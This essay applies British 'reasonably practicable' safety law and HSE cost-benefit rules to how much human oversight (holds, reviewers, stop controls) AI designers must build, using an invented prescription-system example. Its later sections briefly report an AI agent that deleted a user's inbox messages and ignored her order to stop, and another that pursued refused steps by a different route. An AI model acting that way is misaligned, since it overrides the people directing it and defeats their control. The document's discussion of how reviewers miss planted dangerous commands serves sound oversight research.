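# How Much Human Oversight Must AI Designers Build? The Test of Reasonable Practicability

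## The duty to build oversight and the meaning of "reasonably practicable"

Human oversight of an artificial intelligence (AI) system means the arrangements that let people see what the system is doing, judge whether an action is harmful and stop it before the harm occurs. The designer, who designs or develops the system, decides what oversight it can support. The operator, the organisation that puts the system to use, staffs that oversight. The European Union's AI Act calls them the "provider" and the "deployer".

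British safety law has long had a rule for how far someone who creates a risk must go in reducing it. A precaution is "reasonably practicable", and therefore compulsory, unless the money, time and trouble it takes are grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The rule is relevant to every designer of an AI system, who must decide how much human oversight is enough. A designer can always add a longer delay before the system's decisions take effect, another person to check them, or a better control for stopping them. Each addition prevents some further harm but takes more money, time or trouble.

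### Oversight capacity

Oversight capacity is what a system and its surroundings provide so that people can notice, judge and stop a harmful action in time. Its three parts are delay, staffing and interruptibility. Delay is usually a hold, a built-in interval between the system's decision and its effect, during which a person can intervene. Staffing means reviewers, whose job is to check or stop the system's actions. Interruptibility is the degree to which someone can stop the system partway and leave it in a safe state.

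The parts of an oversight system depend on one another. Suppose an AI system approves repeat prescriptions and holds each approval for a time before anyone dispenses the medicine. The hold achieves nothing unless a reviewer checks the waiting approvals. A reviewer who spots a dangerous dose then needs a control that cancels that one approval. If the only control shuts down the whole system and stops every other patient's medicine, the reviewer has a good reason to hesitate.

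The operator hires the reviewers, but the designer strongly influences whether they can do the job, because the designer decides how many cases the system sends them, what information they see and how long they have.

### Why the duty falls before the harm

In moral philosophy, the principle "ought implies can" holds that a person has a duty to do something only if they are able to do it. A reviewer who sees an action two seconds before it takes effect, on a screen with forty others, cannot judge it in time and so has no duty to stop it. But the designer could have prevented the resulting harm months earlier by building in a longer hold or sending the reviewer fewer cases. If anyone had a duty concerning this harm, it was the people who were deciding at that earlier point whether a later intervention would be possible.

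"Ought implies can" removes duties from people who cannot perform them, but it never gives a duty to anybody else. A designer could agree with everything above about the reviewer and still conclude that nobody was responsible for the harm. The argument therefore needs a second premise, that whoever creates a risk to others must take steps to control it. British safety law supplies one. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces much of that law, explains how it makes decisions in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001). According to that document, responsibility for controlling a risk usually falls on the person who creates it or who can do something to prevent or minimise it. The designer of an AI system will often fit both descriptions.

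Given the second premise, it matters a great deal when we ask what a person "can" do. If only ability at the moment of harm counted, a designer could escape all responsibility by making a system too fast for anyone to stop. It makes sense to ask during design, while the designer can still choose the length of the hold.

The same reasoning limits the duty to what the designer controls, a restriction that also appears in section 6 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, the provision on designers. A reviewer who has the capacity to intervene, with enough time and a working stop control, may still let a bad action through, but that failure can breach the reviewer's own duty. Some systems may not allow capable review under any design, which raises the separate question of whether anyone should run them.

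None of this specifies how much oversight designers must build. Every extra hour of delay makes some further intervention possible, so an unqualified duty to make intervention possible would have no limit. The courts faced the same problem in mining cases.

### Edwards v National Coal Board

The leading case is *Edwards v National Coal Board*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 1949. Gilles (2002) sets out the facts and arguments in *The Emergence of Cost-Benefit Balancing in English Negligence Law*. A mineworker was walking along an underground road when a large part of its side fell and killed him. The cause was a "glassy slant", a mass of hard, slippery material that does not bind properly with what lies next to it. This one was a fossilised tree, and the trial judge found that no inspection could have detected it. The man's widow sued the National Coal Board, the public body that had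 taken over the country's mines less than a year before the accident.

The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to make the roof and sides of every travelling road secure. An owner who failed to do so had only one defence, that avoiding the breach was not reasonably practicable, and had to prove it. The owners had secured the sides along about half of the four-hundred-yard road. The widow's lawyers said the owners should have timbered the rest. The Board replied that nothing had pointed to this defect, so the claim amounted to a demand for props and lining along every road in every mine, an impossible burden. Her lawyers answered that cost was irrelevant to the defence and that the court should not hear evidence about it.

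The trial judge found for the Board, and the Court of Appeal unanimously reversed him. All three appeal judges nevertheless rejected the widow's last argument, accepting that the cost of a precaution could in principle excuse an owner from taking it. Lord Justice Tucker said that a court must always weigh the risk against the measures needed to eliminate it, and that the greater the risk, "the less will be the weight to be given to the factor of cost". Lord Justice Asquith said that the owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, and escapes liability only by showing a gross disproportion between them, "the risk being insignificant in relation to the sacrifice". The owner must make this comparison before the accident.

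The Board lost because it had not offered enough evidence of risk and cost, either for this road or for its mines as a whole. According to CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board [1949] 1 All ER 743 (CA)* (2017), a case summary by a British advice organisation, the Board's officials had never considered whether supporting this roadway was reasonably practicable, although more than half of the existing roads already had artificial support. A designer who releases an AI system without asking whether a longer hold was feasible is in a similar position. The longer hold may have been too costly, but the designer must prove that, and should have worked it out before release.

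The judges disagreed about how much of the mines to consider when weighing risk against cost. Lord Justice Singleton looked only at the road where the man died. Lord Justice Asquith was prepared to consider either that road or the mines as a whole. Lord Justice Tucker looked mainly at the particular part of the mine, but he would also have listened to evidence that the Board planned to secure all its roads, giving some areas priority, and had not yet reached this one. The choice matters because a precaution that is too expensive to apply everywhere may be cheap in the one place that needs it. HSE now tells its inspectors to expect duty-holders (those on whom the law places a safety duty) to assess risk across the whole system, then check whether a measure too costly to apply throughout is still reasonably practicable where the risk is high or the cost low. For an AI system, this means that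 a designer who shows that nobody could afford to review every action would still need to address whether people could review the most dangerous ones.

### Possible, practicable and reasonably practicable

Lord Justice Asquith called "reasonably practicable" a narrower term than "physically possible". An example from Mr Justice Maule, recalled in a Commons debate (Hansard, 1954), illustrates the difference. A man drops a shilling into deep water. Some device might bring it up, but the labour and time involved mean that recovering it is not reasonably practicable.

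Parliament has also imposed stricter safety duties. Some have no qualification, while others apply "so far as practicable", which, as Gilles explains, came to mean that the duty-holder must take every feasible precaution regardless of cost. Adding "reasonably" allows the duty-holder to take cost into account.

Once the test takes expense and trouble into account, people can reach different conclusions from the same facts. Lord Justice Asquith took his approach from Lord Atkin's opinion in *Coltness Iron v Sharp* (1938), another mining case. An engineer had removed the guard from a machine to repair and test it, and a colleague who came over to watch put his hand in the moving parts. Lord Atkin accepted that a temporary barrier was feasible, but the danger lasted only a few minutes in a place where few people went, and he thought the time, trouble and expense of any other protection disproportionate.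 The trial judge had thought the opposite, reasoning that a couple of trestles or planks would have been enough. Gilles concludes that English judges do this weighing by intuition, with little attempt at measurement. That is a weakness for anyone who hopes the test will give a designer a number.

HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for the regulator's own staff, starts from the presumption that the duty-holder will adopt a safety measure, so the duty-holder has to justify leaving it out. It gives two extreme cases. Spending £1 million to spare five members of staff bruised knees is obviously grossly disproportionate, and spending £1 million to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously proportionate. Most decisions about oversight fall between the two, and how far the cost can exceed the benefit before it is grossly disproportionate depends partly on the size of the initial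 risk.

### From the mines to the 1974 Act

The *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* extended the phrase from mines to every workplace. Section 2 requires employers to ensure the health, safety and welfare of their employees so far as is reasonably practicable, and the duty expressly includes safe systems of work and supervision. Section 3 also protects people outside the workforce whom the employer's activities may affect. The Act does not define the phrase. The textbook chapter *Reasonably practicable* explains that the older cases still influence how lawyers read it, although the Act's general duties, unlike the 1911 provision that the widow relied on, create no rights in civil proceedings. *Edwards* has also been influential outside Britain. NOPSEMA's *ALARP* (2015), guidance from Australia's offshore petroleum safety regulator, quotes Lord Justice Asquith's passage and cites a High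 Court of Australia decision that confirmed it.

The test is called either SFAIRP ("so far as is reasonably practicable"), the usual wording in statutes, or ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), the phrase that risk specialists prefer. HSE considers that both call for the same tests, although a formal legal document must use the term in the relevant legislation. Some Australian engineers distinguish the two. Cranenburgh, writing for the professional body Engineers Australia and drawing on the consultants Robinson and Francis, describes ALARP as reducing risk until it meets a target, and SFAIRP as testing every practicable precaution whatever the level of risk.

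### The three bands of risk

Weighing cost against risk leaves open whether some risks are too high to accept whatever it costs to reduce them, and whether others are too small to need reducing. Britain first addressed these questions for nuclear power. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, recommended in 1986 that the regulator publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk from nuclear stations, and HSE did so. *Reducing risks, protecting people* extended the approach to workplace hazards in general. It sorts risks into three bands and gives approximate boundaries between them for the annual risk of death.

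| Band | Yearly risk of death, worker | Yearly risk of death, member of the public | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intolerable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | The activity must stop or change, whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep it |
| Tolerable if ALARP | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million | The activity may continue if the duty-holder keeps the remaining risk as low as reasonably practicable and reviews it periodically |
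| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million | The regulator does not usually ask for more, but the legal duty still applies |

The 2001 document calls the top band "unacceptable", though "intolerable" is the more common name. Its upper limit for the public applies to people on whom others impose a risk in the wider interest of society.

HSE describes these figures as guidelines, warns against treating them as rigid benchmarks, and says the upper limits rarely matter in practice. In 1999/2000 the yearly risk of death was about 1 in 21,000 for construction workers and about 1 in 389,000 in the service sector, both well inside the middle band. HSE may also act when the average risk is low. In the late 1990s the yearly risk of death from domestic gas, averaged over the whole population, was about 1 in 1.5 million, which is in the lowest band. HSE still took firm enforcement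 action where landlords had skipped simple safety checks and put their tenants, often young people, at greater risk. An AI system that is safe on average but dangerous for one group of users invites the same response.

### Applying the test to AI

The test developed around rock falls and unguarded machines, and the 1974 Act protects health, safety and welfare. An employer whose AI system could injure its staff or customers already has duties under sections 2 and 3, because those sections are not limited to particular kinds of equipment. Using the test to decide how much oversight AI designers in general must build extends it beyond those duties, most of all where the harm is a wrongly refused loan or a leaked file. Some regulators already extend the test this way in the fields they oversee. The risk bands are harder to extend than the weighing of risk against sacrifice, because HSE has proposed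 numerical limits only for a few categories of risk, chiefly the risk of death.

The older material does cover new technology that has no industry standard yet. For such technology, HSE expects duty-holders to follow existing good practice as far as it goes and then consider what more they could do. HSE presumes they will do it unless a first-principles comparison of the risk with the sacrifice shows that the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate.

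## Turning delay, staffing and interruptibility into a measure of risk

To weigh risk against sacrifice, a designer needs a figure for the risk that each measure removes. A designer may know that a system holds every decision for five minutes while one person watches, but not how many people would be harmed under that arrangement, or how many fewer with a longer hold. Calculating those figures is mostly multiplication, though some of the inputs are hard to obtain.

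### The risk formula

To catch a harmful action, a reviewer has to look at it, recognise that it is wrong and stop it before the damage happens. Coverage is the share of actions that reviewers can look at. Detection is the chance that a reviewer who looks at a wrong action spots the error. Timeliness is the chance that noticing, deciding and acting all fit inside the time available. Multiplying them gives the catch rate, the share of harmful actions that oversight stops, and the remaining harm follows from that:

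Catch rate = coverage × detection × timeliness

Deaths per year = actions per year × share dangerously wrong × chance that a dangerous error kills × (1 − catch rate)

The same sum works for injuries or wrongly refused loans, provided someone can estimate how often an uncaught error leads to one.

Because the factors multiply, one low factor keeps the whole result low. Suppose reviewers look at every action and spot nine errors in ten, but can act in time on only one in ten of those, so the catch rate is 9%. Perfect detection would raise it to 10%, while holding actions long enough for reviewers to act in time on nine in ten would raise it to 81%. The designer of that system should work on the hold first and reviewer training later.

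Each factor must describe what happens once the previous step has succeeded, so detection counts only errors in actions that reviewers open. Coverage is the share of dangerous actions that reach a reviewer, which equals the share of all actions that do so only if reviewers choose at random. A system that refers its doubtful cases to a person can achieve high coverage with few reviews, but it will miss the errors it makes with confidence.

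Safety engineers already do this kind of calculation. Chambers (2025), an HSE scientist, applies it to a self-driving factory vehicle in *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems*, a set of conference slides that do not represent HSE policy. In the example, a navigation error that would otherwise cause a collision occurs once in ten years. Four layers of protection could prevent the collision, and two of them depend on people: an operator who can override the vehicle remotely and an emergency stop button. Chambers assumes that each of these two layers fails one time in ten. Multiplying the error rate by the failure probabilities of all four layers gives one collision in a million years, which meets the target of one in 100,000 years.

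The slides note that the remote operator may be tired or slow to respond, and they warn against assuming that layers of protection are independent. The emergency button is independent of the AI software, but someone still has to notice that the vehicle is going wrong and press it. If a single lapse of attention defeats both the override and the button, the two count as one layer, and the estimated collision rate rises to one in 100,000 years, which only just meets the target.

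### How the factors fail

Coverage fails when a system produces more actions than its reviewers have time to read. Detection and timeliness can fail even with plenty of staff. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that an overseer is effective only with causal power over the system or its effects, enough knowledge of the situation to know what to do and when ("epistemic access"), self-control, and intentions that fit the role.

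Whether overseers detect an error depends largely on their epistemic access. Automation bias, the habit of accepting a system's output instead of checking it, weakens that access. The bias grows as the system improves, because it is rational to pay less attention to a system that rarely errs. If nothing bad happens for a while, overseers may develop what the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey call "learned carelessness". An AI system that makes one dangerous error in 10,000 creates conditions that favor it.

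Whether an overseer can act in time depends largely on their causal power. An overseer has no such power if the stop button is broken or the workplace ignores their decisions. Sterz and colleagues point out that time pressure causes two problems. A reviewer with a few seconds to respond may not understand the warning, and a control that works only for a split second may stop working before the reviewer can press it.

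People may do less than their equipment allows because of limited self-control or conflicting intentions. Watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles may be too dull for anyone to stay attentive. A manager who must both find the best job candidates and correct the hiring system's unfairness has a reason to overlook some of it. If an employer requires a written report after every override, reviewers may override less often, even when they should.

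Sterz and colleagues treat the effectiveness of human oversight as a matter of degree and do not say how effective it must be in a given setting. The test of reasonable practicability offers a way to decide this once effectiveness is expressed as a number.

### The prescription example

The figures in this example are invented. The AI system that approves repeat prescriptions handles 200,000 approvals a year, or about 23 an hour around the clock. One approval in 10,000 is dangerously wrong, which makes 20 a year, and one in 100 of those errors kills the patient if nobody catches it. With no oversight, the system would cause 0.2 deaths a year, or one every five years.

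A reviewer takes four minutes to check an approval and spots 75% of the dangerous errors in the approvals they check. One reviewer can therefore check at most 15 approvals an hour, or 66% of the total, and catches about half the errors (0.66 × 0.75). Two reviewers can check up to 30 an hour, which is enough to cover every approval. They are busy 76% of the time and can catch about 75% of the errors.

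The designer is considering three versions. Option A has a log and a stop switch but no hold, so its 10% catch rate covers only errors that somebody spots in the log and reverses before the patient takes the medicine.

| Option | Hold | Reviewers on duty at all hours | Dangerous errors caught | Deaths left per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No oversight | None | None | None | 0.20 |
| A | None (log and stop switch) | None | 10% | 0.18 |
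| B | 5 minutes | 1 | About 50% | 0.10 |
| C | 30 minutes | 2 | About 75% | 0.05 |

Option C prevents three-quarters of the deaths, but it requires a second reviewer and makes patients wait longer.

The figures also place the system in HSE's risk bands. Without oversight, each approval carries a one-in-a-million chance of death. A patient with a monthly prescription therefore faces an annual risk of 12 in a million, or about 1 in 83,000, which is in the middle band. Option C cuts the annual risk to about three in a million, which is still in the middle band, so the designer has to weigh cost against risk for every option.

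### Why two reviewers still need a hold

Two reviewers who are busy 76% of the time can still open some approvals too late if the hold is short or absent, because approvals arrive at random. Six may come in ten minutes, followed by none for the next eight. Part of the burst then takes effect before anyone opens it, and the reviewers cannot use the quiet spell to check later approvals in advance.

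We can use queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, to calculate how much the reviewers miss. The table below assumes that approvals arrive at random, that review times vary randomly around an average of four minutes, and that a reviewer must open each approval at least four minutes before its hold runs out.

| Hold | Longest an approval can wait for a reviewer | Approvals nobody opens in time | Deaths left per year |
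|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | No wait possible | 31% | 0.10 |
| 5 minutes | 1 minute | 25% | 0.09 |
| 10 minutes | 6 minutes | 10% | 0.07 |
| 15 minutes | 11 minutes | 5% | 0.06 |
| 30 minutes | 26 minutes | Under 1% | 0.05 |

With a four-minute hold, two reviewers leave as many deaths as Option B does with one. Paying a second reviewer achieves very little until the hold is long enough for the reviewers to work through a burst. Most of the gain from a longer hold comes in the first 15 minutes, and each minute after that adds less.

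Option B's figure of 0.10 assumes that the single reviewer always has an approval waiting. With a five-minute hold, the reviewer will sometimes be idle, because some approvals in a burst will expire while the reviewer is busy with others. The same queueing calculation puts Option B nearer 0.13, but the example keeps 0.10, which is more generous to Option B.

### Stops that come too late and stops that do harm

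The time available for a stop ends at the irreversible step. In the prescription example, that step is the patient taking the medicine, so a control that works only afterwards removes none of the risk from that prescription. When a system takes a series of irreversible actions, each one adds to the loss. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes how a safety researcher told an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with software tools, to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and carried on when she told it to stop. A working stop would have saved only the messages still in the inbox.

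Cancelling one action may also fail to stop the agent from pursuing its goal. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) quotes a software practitioner who refused several of an agent's requests, watched it continue by another route, and could no longer tell whether it was respecting the limit. Coverage and detection were fine in that case, but the design let the practitioner refuse individual steps without providing a reliable way to end the attempt.

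The value of a switch that halts the whole system depends on how errors arise. If the 20 dangerous approvals a year are unrelated, the next one is on average 18 days away, so halting the system after one of them prevents almost nothing. But if a faulty update makes one approval in 100 dangerous, the system produces more than five dangerous approvals a day. An operator who halts it after one day instead of seven then prevents about 33 of them, or 0.33 deaths, which is more than a normal year's total with no oversight. An average annual error rate does not show this difference, so the designer should run the formula separately for faults that repeat.

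Stopping can also injure people. A halt delays about 550 prescriptions a day, and some of those patients will be running out of medicine they cannot safely miss. Individual cancellations have the same effect when the reviewer is wrong. Suppose the reviewers in Option C mistakenly cancel one sound approval in 100. That delays medicine for about 2,000 patients a year in order to catch 15 dangerous errors. If one in 40,000 of those delays proved fatal, the mistakes would add 0.05 deaths a year and double the risk that Option C leaves. The full formula therefore needs another term:

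Deaths caused by stopping = number of stops × chance that a stop kills

A designer can reduce this term by making a stop less drastic. Cancelling one approval and passing the request to a pharmacist does less harm than refusing it, and a halt that sends all new requests to human staff does less harm than one that leaves them unprocessed.

### How well people oversee AI

The formula gives a precise result however unreliable its inputs, and the figure of three errors in four is invented. Research on how people oversee AI gives reasons to expect a lower figure.

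Evidence on coverage comes from software companies, where AI now writes code faster than colleagues can read it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues normally review before it is merged. The company reached the goal in the tenth month, when total volume had risen to 3.1 times its early-2025 level but the number of reviewers had risen to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to check.

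The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a review with a written comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, but approved twice as many changes without comment as before. Automated reviewers filled much of the gap. Human review coverage at this company was therefore 68% if approval without comment counts as review, and could be as low as 21% if it does not.

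The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise, which could mean that the missing human reviews had not been preventing much. He and colleagues read the result as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they caution that many defects and incidents do not lead to a reversal. The company was also unusually favourable to AI and set no limit on spending on the tools.

Detection is harder to measure, because somebody has to know which actions were wrong. The largest test comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code is a coding agent that writes and runs code on a developer's computer and, in manual mode, asks permission as it goes. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use it in a test environment. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and the testers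 refused it only 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic published this to support replacing manual approval with its own automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose by approving, so the same people might have been more careful at work. Low stakes are a weaker explanation for the decline over a session, since the testers had as little at stake at the start as at the end.

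Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests in ordinary use. This is consistent with approving out of habit but does not prove it, because most of the requests are probably harmless. The same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, so they do push back when a request gives them something to think about. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that repeated approval can reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver as well as growing trust. Among 290 reports of trouble with coding agents and users' files, *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the agent's actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the request showed a command without making its effect on the files clear. Some reports involved both.

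People may do better with plainer requests and a shorter session. Yan had 34 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, approving or refusing each one. Seven of the actions went beyond what the person had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a pass to an airport lounge. Participants blocked 59.6% of these, spending about eight seconds on each decision. They also refused about 6% of the actions the task required. At that rate, the reviewers in the prescription example would wrongly delay about 12,000 approvals a year.

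The participants' performance also depended heavily on the type of action. Four in five refused to let the agent announce publicly that they were travelling, but only about one in eight refused to let it make an unrequested phone call to the airport. A single detection rate for all errors would hide such differences, and a safety calculation needs the rate for errors that could kill.

Reducing the number of requests is an obvious remedy for fatigue. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a hypothetical safeguard that asks a reviewer about five actions with one that asks about hundreds. It argues that the second can be less safe because the reviewer will be approving requests without much thought by the time the dangerous one arrives. In terms of the formula, raising coverage can lower detection. But in Yan's study, another group of participants set standing rules in advance and so saw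 about 11 requests instead of 18, yet they approved two-thirds of the excessive actions that reached them, against 40% in the group that saw everything. The comparison is loose, because people who had banned a type of action never received requests about it. Still, it gives designers no reason to assume that fewer requests will lead to better decisions.

Evidence on haste is thinner. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), people judged whether content came from an AI and whether it was true. Those who took more than 34 seconds over an item were right about its truth 74.1% of the time, against 67.3% for faster answers. They were right about whether an AI had produced it 56.4% of the time, against 47.8%. Participants set their own pace, so harder items or less careful people may account for some of the gap. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) said they put finishing the task ahead of understanding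 the AI's output when time was short. Both studies suggest that haste weakens review, but neither measures how much less a reviewer detects when a four-minute check has to be done in two.

The evidence closest to the prescription example comes from a randomised trial, *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, in which pharmacists checked medicines in a mock online task. Wrong advice from an AI that did not show how confident it was made them less accurate. Every dangerous approval in the example is wrong advice of this kind, so a rate taken from pharmacists working alone would be too optimistic. The trial was small, and the pharmacists working without AI saw different images from the others.

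Experienced users of coding agents appear to have moved away from checking each action. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a news report on Anthropic's data, new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with about 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, at about 9% of steps compared with 5%. Letting the agent work and stepping in when it goes wrong can be sensible for code that a developer can restore. But if an action is irreversible, stepping in afterwards cannot undo it, however experienced the user.

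### What the data can supply

A designer can test the range of detection rates found in the studies. If detection in Option C fell from 75% to 50%, two tired reviewers would leave 0.10 deaths a year, the same as one alert reviewer under Option B. At the 13.6% detection rate that Anthropic measured, Option C would leave 0.17, barely better than Option A. The second reviewer and longer hold would then prevent 0.01 deaths a year instead of 0.05, because extra coverage helps only when reviewers detect the problem. To justify or refuse a larger staff, a designer needs to know which end of that range applies.

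None of the studies can settle the question for a different task. Recognizing a command that would wipe a disk takes different knowledge from recognizing a dose that is wrong for one patient's kidneys, and the reviewers differ in training and in what they stand to lose. Errors are also far more common in the experiments than in real work. Yan's participants saw seven excessive actions in 18. Each reviewer in Option C would see a dangerous approval about once in 880 hours, roughly twice a year in a full-time job, and nobody has shown how alert people remain when errors are that rare.

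The error rate that reviewers expect can by itself affect how much they check. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this on AI models acting as reviewers. When the prompt gave an error rate of 3% but the true rate was 30%, the models looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews. When the prompt gave the true rate, they looked something up in every review. Whenever they looked up a line that exposed the error, they corrected it. If people behave the same way, which the experiment did not test, telling reviewers that a system is very reliable will make them check less often.

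A designer can measure detection directly by planting errors among real cases and counting how many the reviewers catch. *Counting the Bandages* cites evidence that planted errors can make detection look better than it is, so the result is best read as an upper limit. The system's error rate needs separate evidence. The same paper gives a rule of thumb that dividing three by a given rate gives roughly the number of approvals that must be audited, with no dangerous errors found, to show that such errors are rarer than that rate. For a rate of one in 10,000, that means checking 30,000 approvals, or nearly two months of the system's output.

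## Which costs and lost benefits count

A designer must compare the number of deaths a longer hold would prevent with the sacrifice it would require. A designer who would rather not pay for a second reviewer has a reason to overstate the sacrifice, so Britain's safety regulators have set out what counts towards it. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* explains how inspectors check a duty-holder's cost-benefit analysis, which expresses the costs and benefits of a measure in money so that people can compare them.

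### The regulators' rules

HSE lets a duty-holder count the cost of installing and operating a measure, training people to use it and any additional maintenance. For a hold, that means the software that queues the system's decisions and shows them to a reviewer. For a stop control, it means building and testing the control and giving staff practice with it. For a reviewer post, it is mostly wages. Keeping one reviewer on duty at all hours takes 8,760 hours of work a year, or roughly five full-time jobs allowing for holidays and sick leave.

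Costs count only if they are necessary for reducing the risk, and HSE rules out "gold plating". A designer cannot count the cost of a new monitoring centre with a stop control if a stop button on the existing screen would do the same job. The designer also cannot count anything the business would have paid for anyway, such as a log it already keeps for billing.

If the operator has to suspend the service to install a measure, the lost business counts as a cost, but HSE expects duty-holders to use planned downtime where they can. A designer can often add a stop control in a scheduled software update, so there is little lost business to count. HSE also accepts that adding a measure to existing plant can cost more than including it in new plant, so the measure may be reasonably practicable only in new plant. Similarly, making an AI system interruptible may cost little at the design stage but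 require rebuilding the system later.

The Office of Rail and Road (ORR), which regulates safety on Britain's railways, adds the cost of borrowing. In the worked example in ORR's *Internal guidance on cost benefit analysis (CBA)* (2016), a company finances a £5.95 million scheme at 6%, which raises the cost by nearly £2 million over ten years. ORR also expects an allowance for optimism bias, the tendency to underestimate a project's cost. Both matter most for a stop control, because the designer pays for it at the start and the benefit comes over years.

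Reviewers' wages recur every year, so analysts discount them, along with future safety benefits, to what they are worth today. HSE expects duty-holders to discount future costs by at least 3.5% a year but future safety benefits by no more than 1.5%, which favours safety. At these rates, £100 of wages paid in ten years counts as £71, while £100 of safety benefit in ten years counts as £86. ORR uses similar rates. It discounts benefits less than costs because the value of preventing a death rises as people's incomes rise.

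Lasting losses of output also count. HSE's example is a new guard that makes a machine less efficient, and ORR's is a measure that slows trains down and loses revenue. If an AI system buys goods at prices valid for one minute, a five-minute hold would make it lose most of its purchases, and its operator could count the lost profit.

When output is delayed rather than lost, HSE lets the company count only interest on the late income and any extra running costs. Oil left in the field while engineers work on the platform, for example, is still there when they finish. A hold on repeat prescriptions is similar, because nearly all of the 200,000 approvals still go through. If the operator earns £10 on each one, a half-hour delay to £2 million of income costs about £6 in interest at 5% a year. Any higher estimate would have to include other costs, such as lost income from patients who leave or the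 staff time spent answering complaints.

The same distinction applies when a designer postpones a launch to build better oversight. HSE looks at whether a plant's life depends on operating time or on the calendar. If the AI system will sell for three years whenever it launches, a two-month delay only defers the income. If a newer system will replace it on about the same date regardless, the designer permanently loses two months' sales and can count that loss.

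Duty-holders deduct any savings from the cost of a safety measure. When ORR consulted the industry, Network Rail, which runs most of the country's rail infrastructure, wanted to let duty-holders decide whether to deduct commercial benefits. ORR's *Internal Guidance on Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA)* (2008) rejected this, because spending that a company avoids through a safety measure reduces the measure's cost. Other respondents wanted to omit costs and savings that they could not estimate with confidence, but ORR told them to use estimates and test high and low values.

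For an AI system, the deduction could be large. The two reviewers in Option C of the prescription example are busy 76% of the time. If they spent the rest of their time on work that the operator would otherwise pay someone else to do, about £134,000 of their wages would be deducted from the cost of oversight. The operator would have to check that the extra work did not distract them from the approvals.

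### Ability to pay

Neither regulator considers whether the duty-holder can afford the measure. HSE says it must give duty-holders a "level playing field", so it ignores their size and finances. It also ignores whether a particular project would remain viable. A start-up and a large company that run the same prescription system therefore need the same oversight. A company also cannot justify leaving a product's decisions unchecked by showing that checks would make the product unprofitable.

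A company's finances affect the calculation indirectly. ORR bases the borrowing cost on what the duty-holder actually pays, so the calculated cost of the same stop control will be somewhat higher for a company that lenders consider risky.

HSE also makes a narrow allowance for the nature of a business. If the "very essence or ethos" of a business depends on a particular design, HSE could not block the business by rejecting that design. The duty-holder would still have to reduce the design's risks as far as reasonably practicable. HSE expects such cases to be rare. A designer of automatic emergency brakes could use this argument against a hold for human review, since a brake that waits for a reviewer is useless. The argument would fail for a repeat prescription service, because patients would still get their medicine after a hold.

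### What the prescription example costs

The yearly costs in the example are invented, like the risk figures.

| Option | Log and stop switch | Reviewer posts | Slower service | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | £20,000 | None | None | £20,000 |
| B | £20,000 | £280,000 (one post) | None | £300,000 |
| C | £20,000 | £560,000 (two posts) | £320,000 | £900,000 |

The £320,000 counts only if the duty-holder bears it. HSE and ORR both exclude costs that fall on other people, including members of the public. ORR leaves out passengers' inconvenience and what they spend on alternative transport, but it includes the compensation a railway company pays them and the revenue it loses.

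A 30-minute hold on 200,000 approvals creates 100,000 hours of waiting, so the £320,000 works out at £3.20 an hour. If it represents the value of patients' time, the duty-holder pays none of it and Option C costs £580,000. If it represents lost profit from patients who switch to another service, plus the cost of compensation and of staff who deal with late prescriptions, all of it counts and Option C costs £900,000. The extra cost of choosing C over B is therefore between £280,000 and £600,000. £900,000 is used here as the highest total the designer could claim, but a real designer would need evidence for it.

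The own-costs rule is awkward when the designer does not run the system, because the operator pays the reviewers. Passenger Focus, which represented passengers in ORR's consultation, raised a similar problem with railways, where one change can impose costs on the owner, operator and maintainer when only one of them is the duty-holder. Network Rail suggested that duty-holders with contracts between them might consider each other's costs. ORR rejected both points and said duty-holders should count only their own costs, including compensation they pay.

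Taken literally, this means that a designer deciding whether to support a second reviewer could ignore £280,000 in wages, since the operator would pay them. The designer would still bear some of that cost if operators paid less for a system that needs more staff. Otherwise, the rule makes oversight look almost free to the designer and so overstates how much oversight is reasonable.

### One activity at a time

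Under ORR's *Assessing whether risks on Britain's railways have been reduced SFAIRP* (2022), the duty-holder must judge cost for each activity that could cause harm. If a precaution for one piece of equipment costs a proportionate amount, the duty-holder should take it, even if it owns many similar pieces. Otherwise, a large company could make almost any precaution look expensive by adding up what it would cost everywhere.

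Suppose 40 operators use the prescription system. Providing Option C for all of them would cost £36 million a year but prevent 40 times as many deaths as providing it for one, so the cost per death prevented would stay the same. Comparing the £36 million with the deaths prevented at only one operator would overstate that cost 40-fold.

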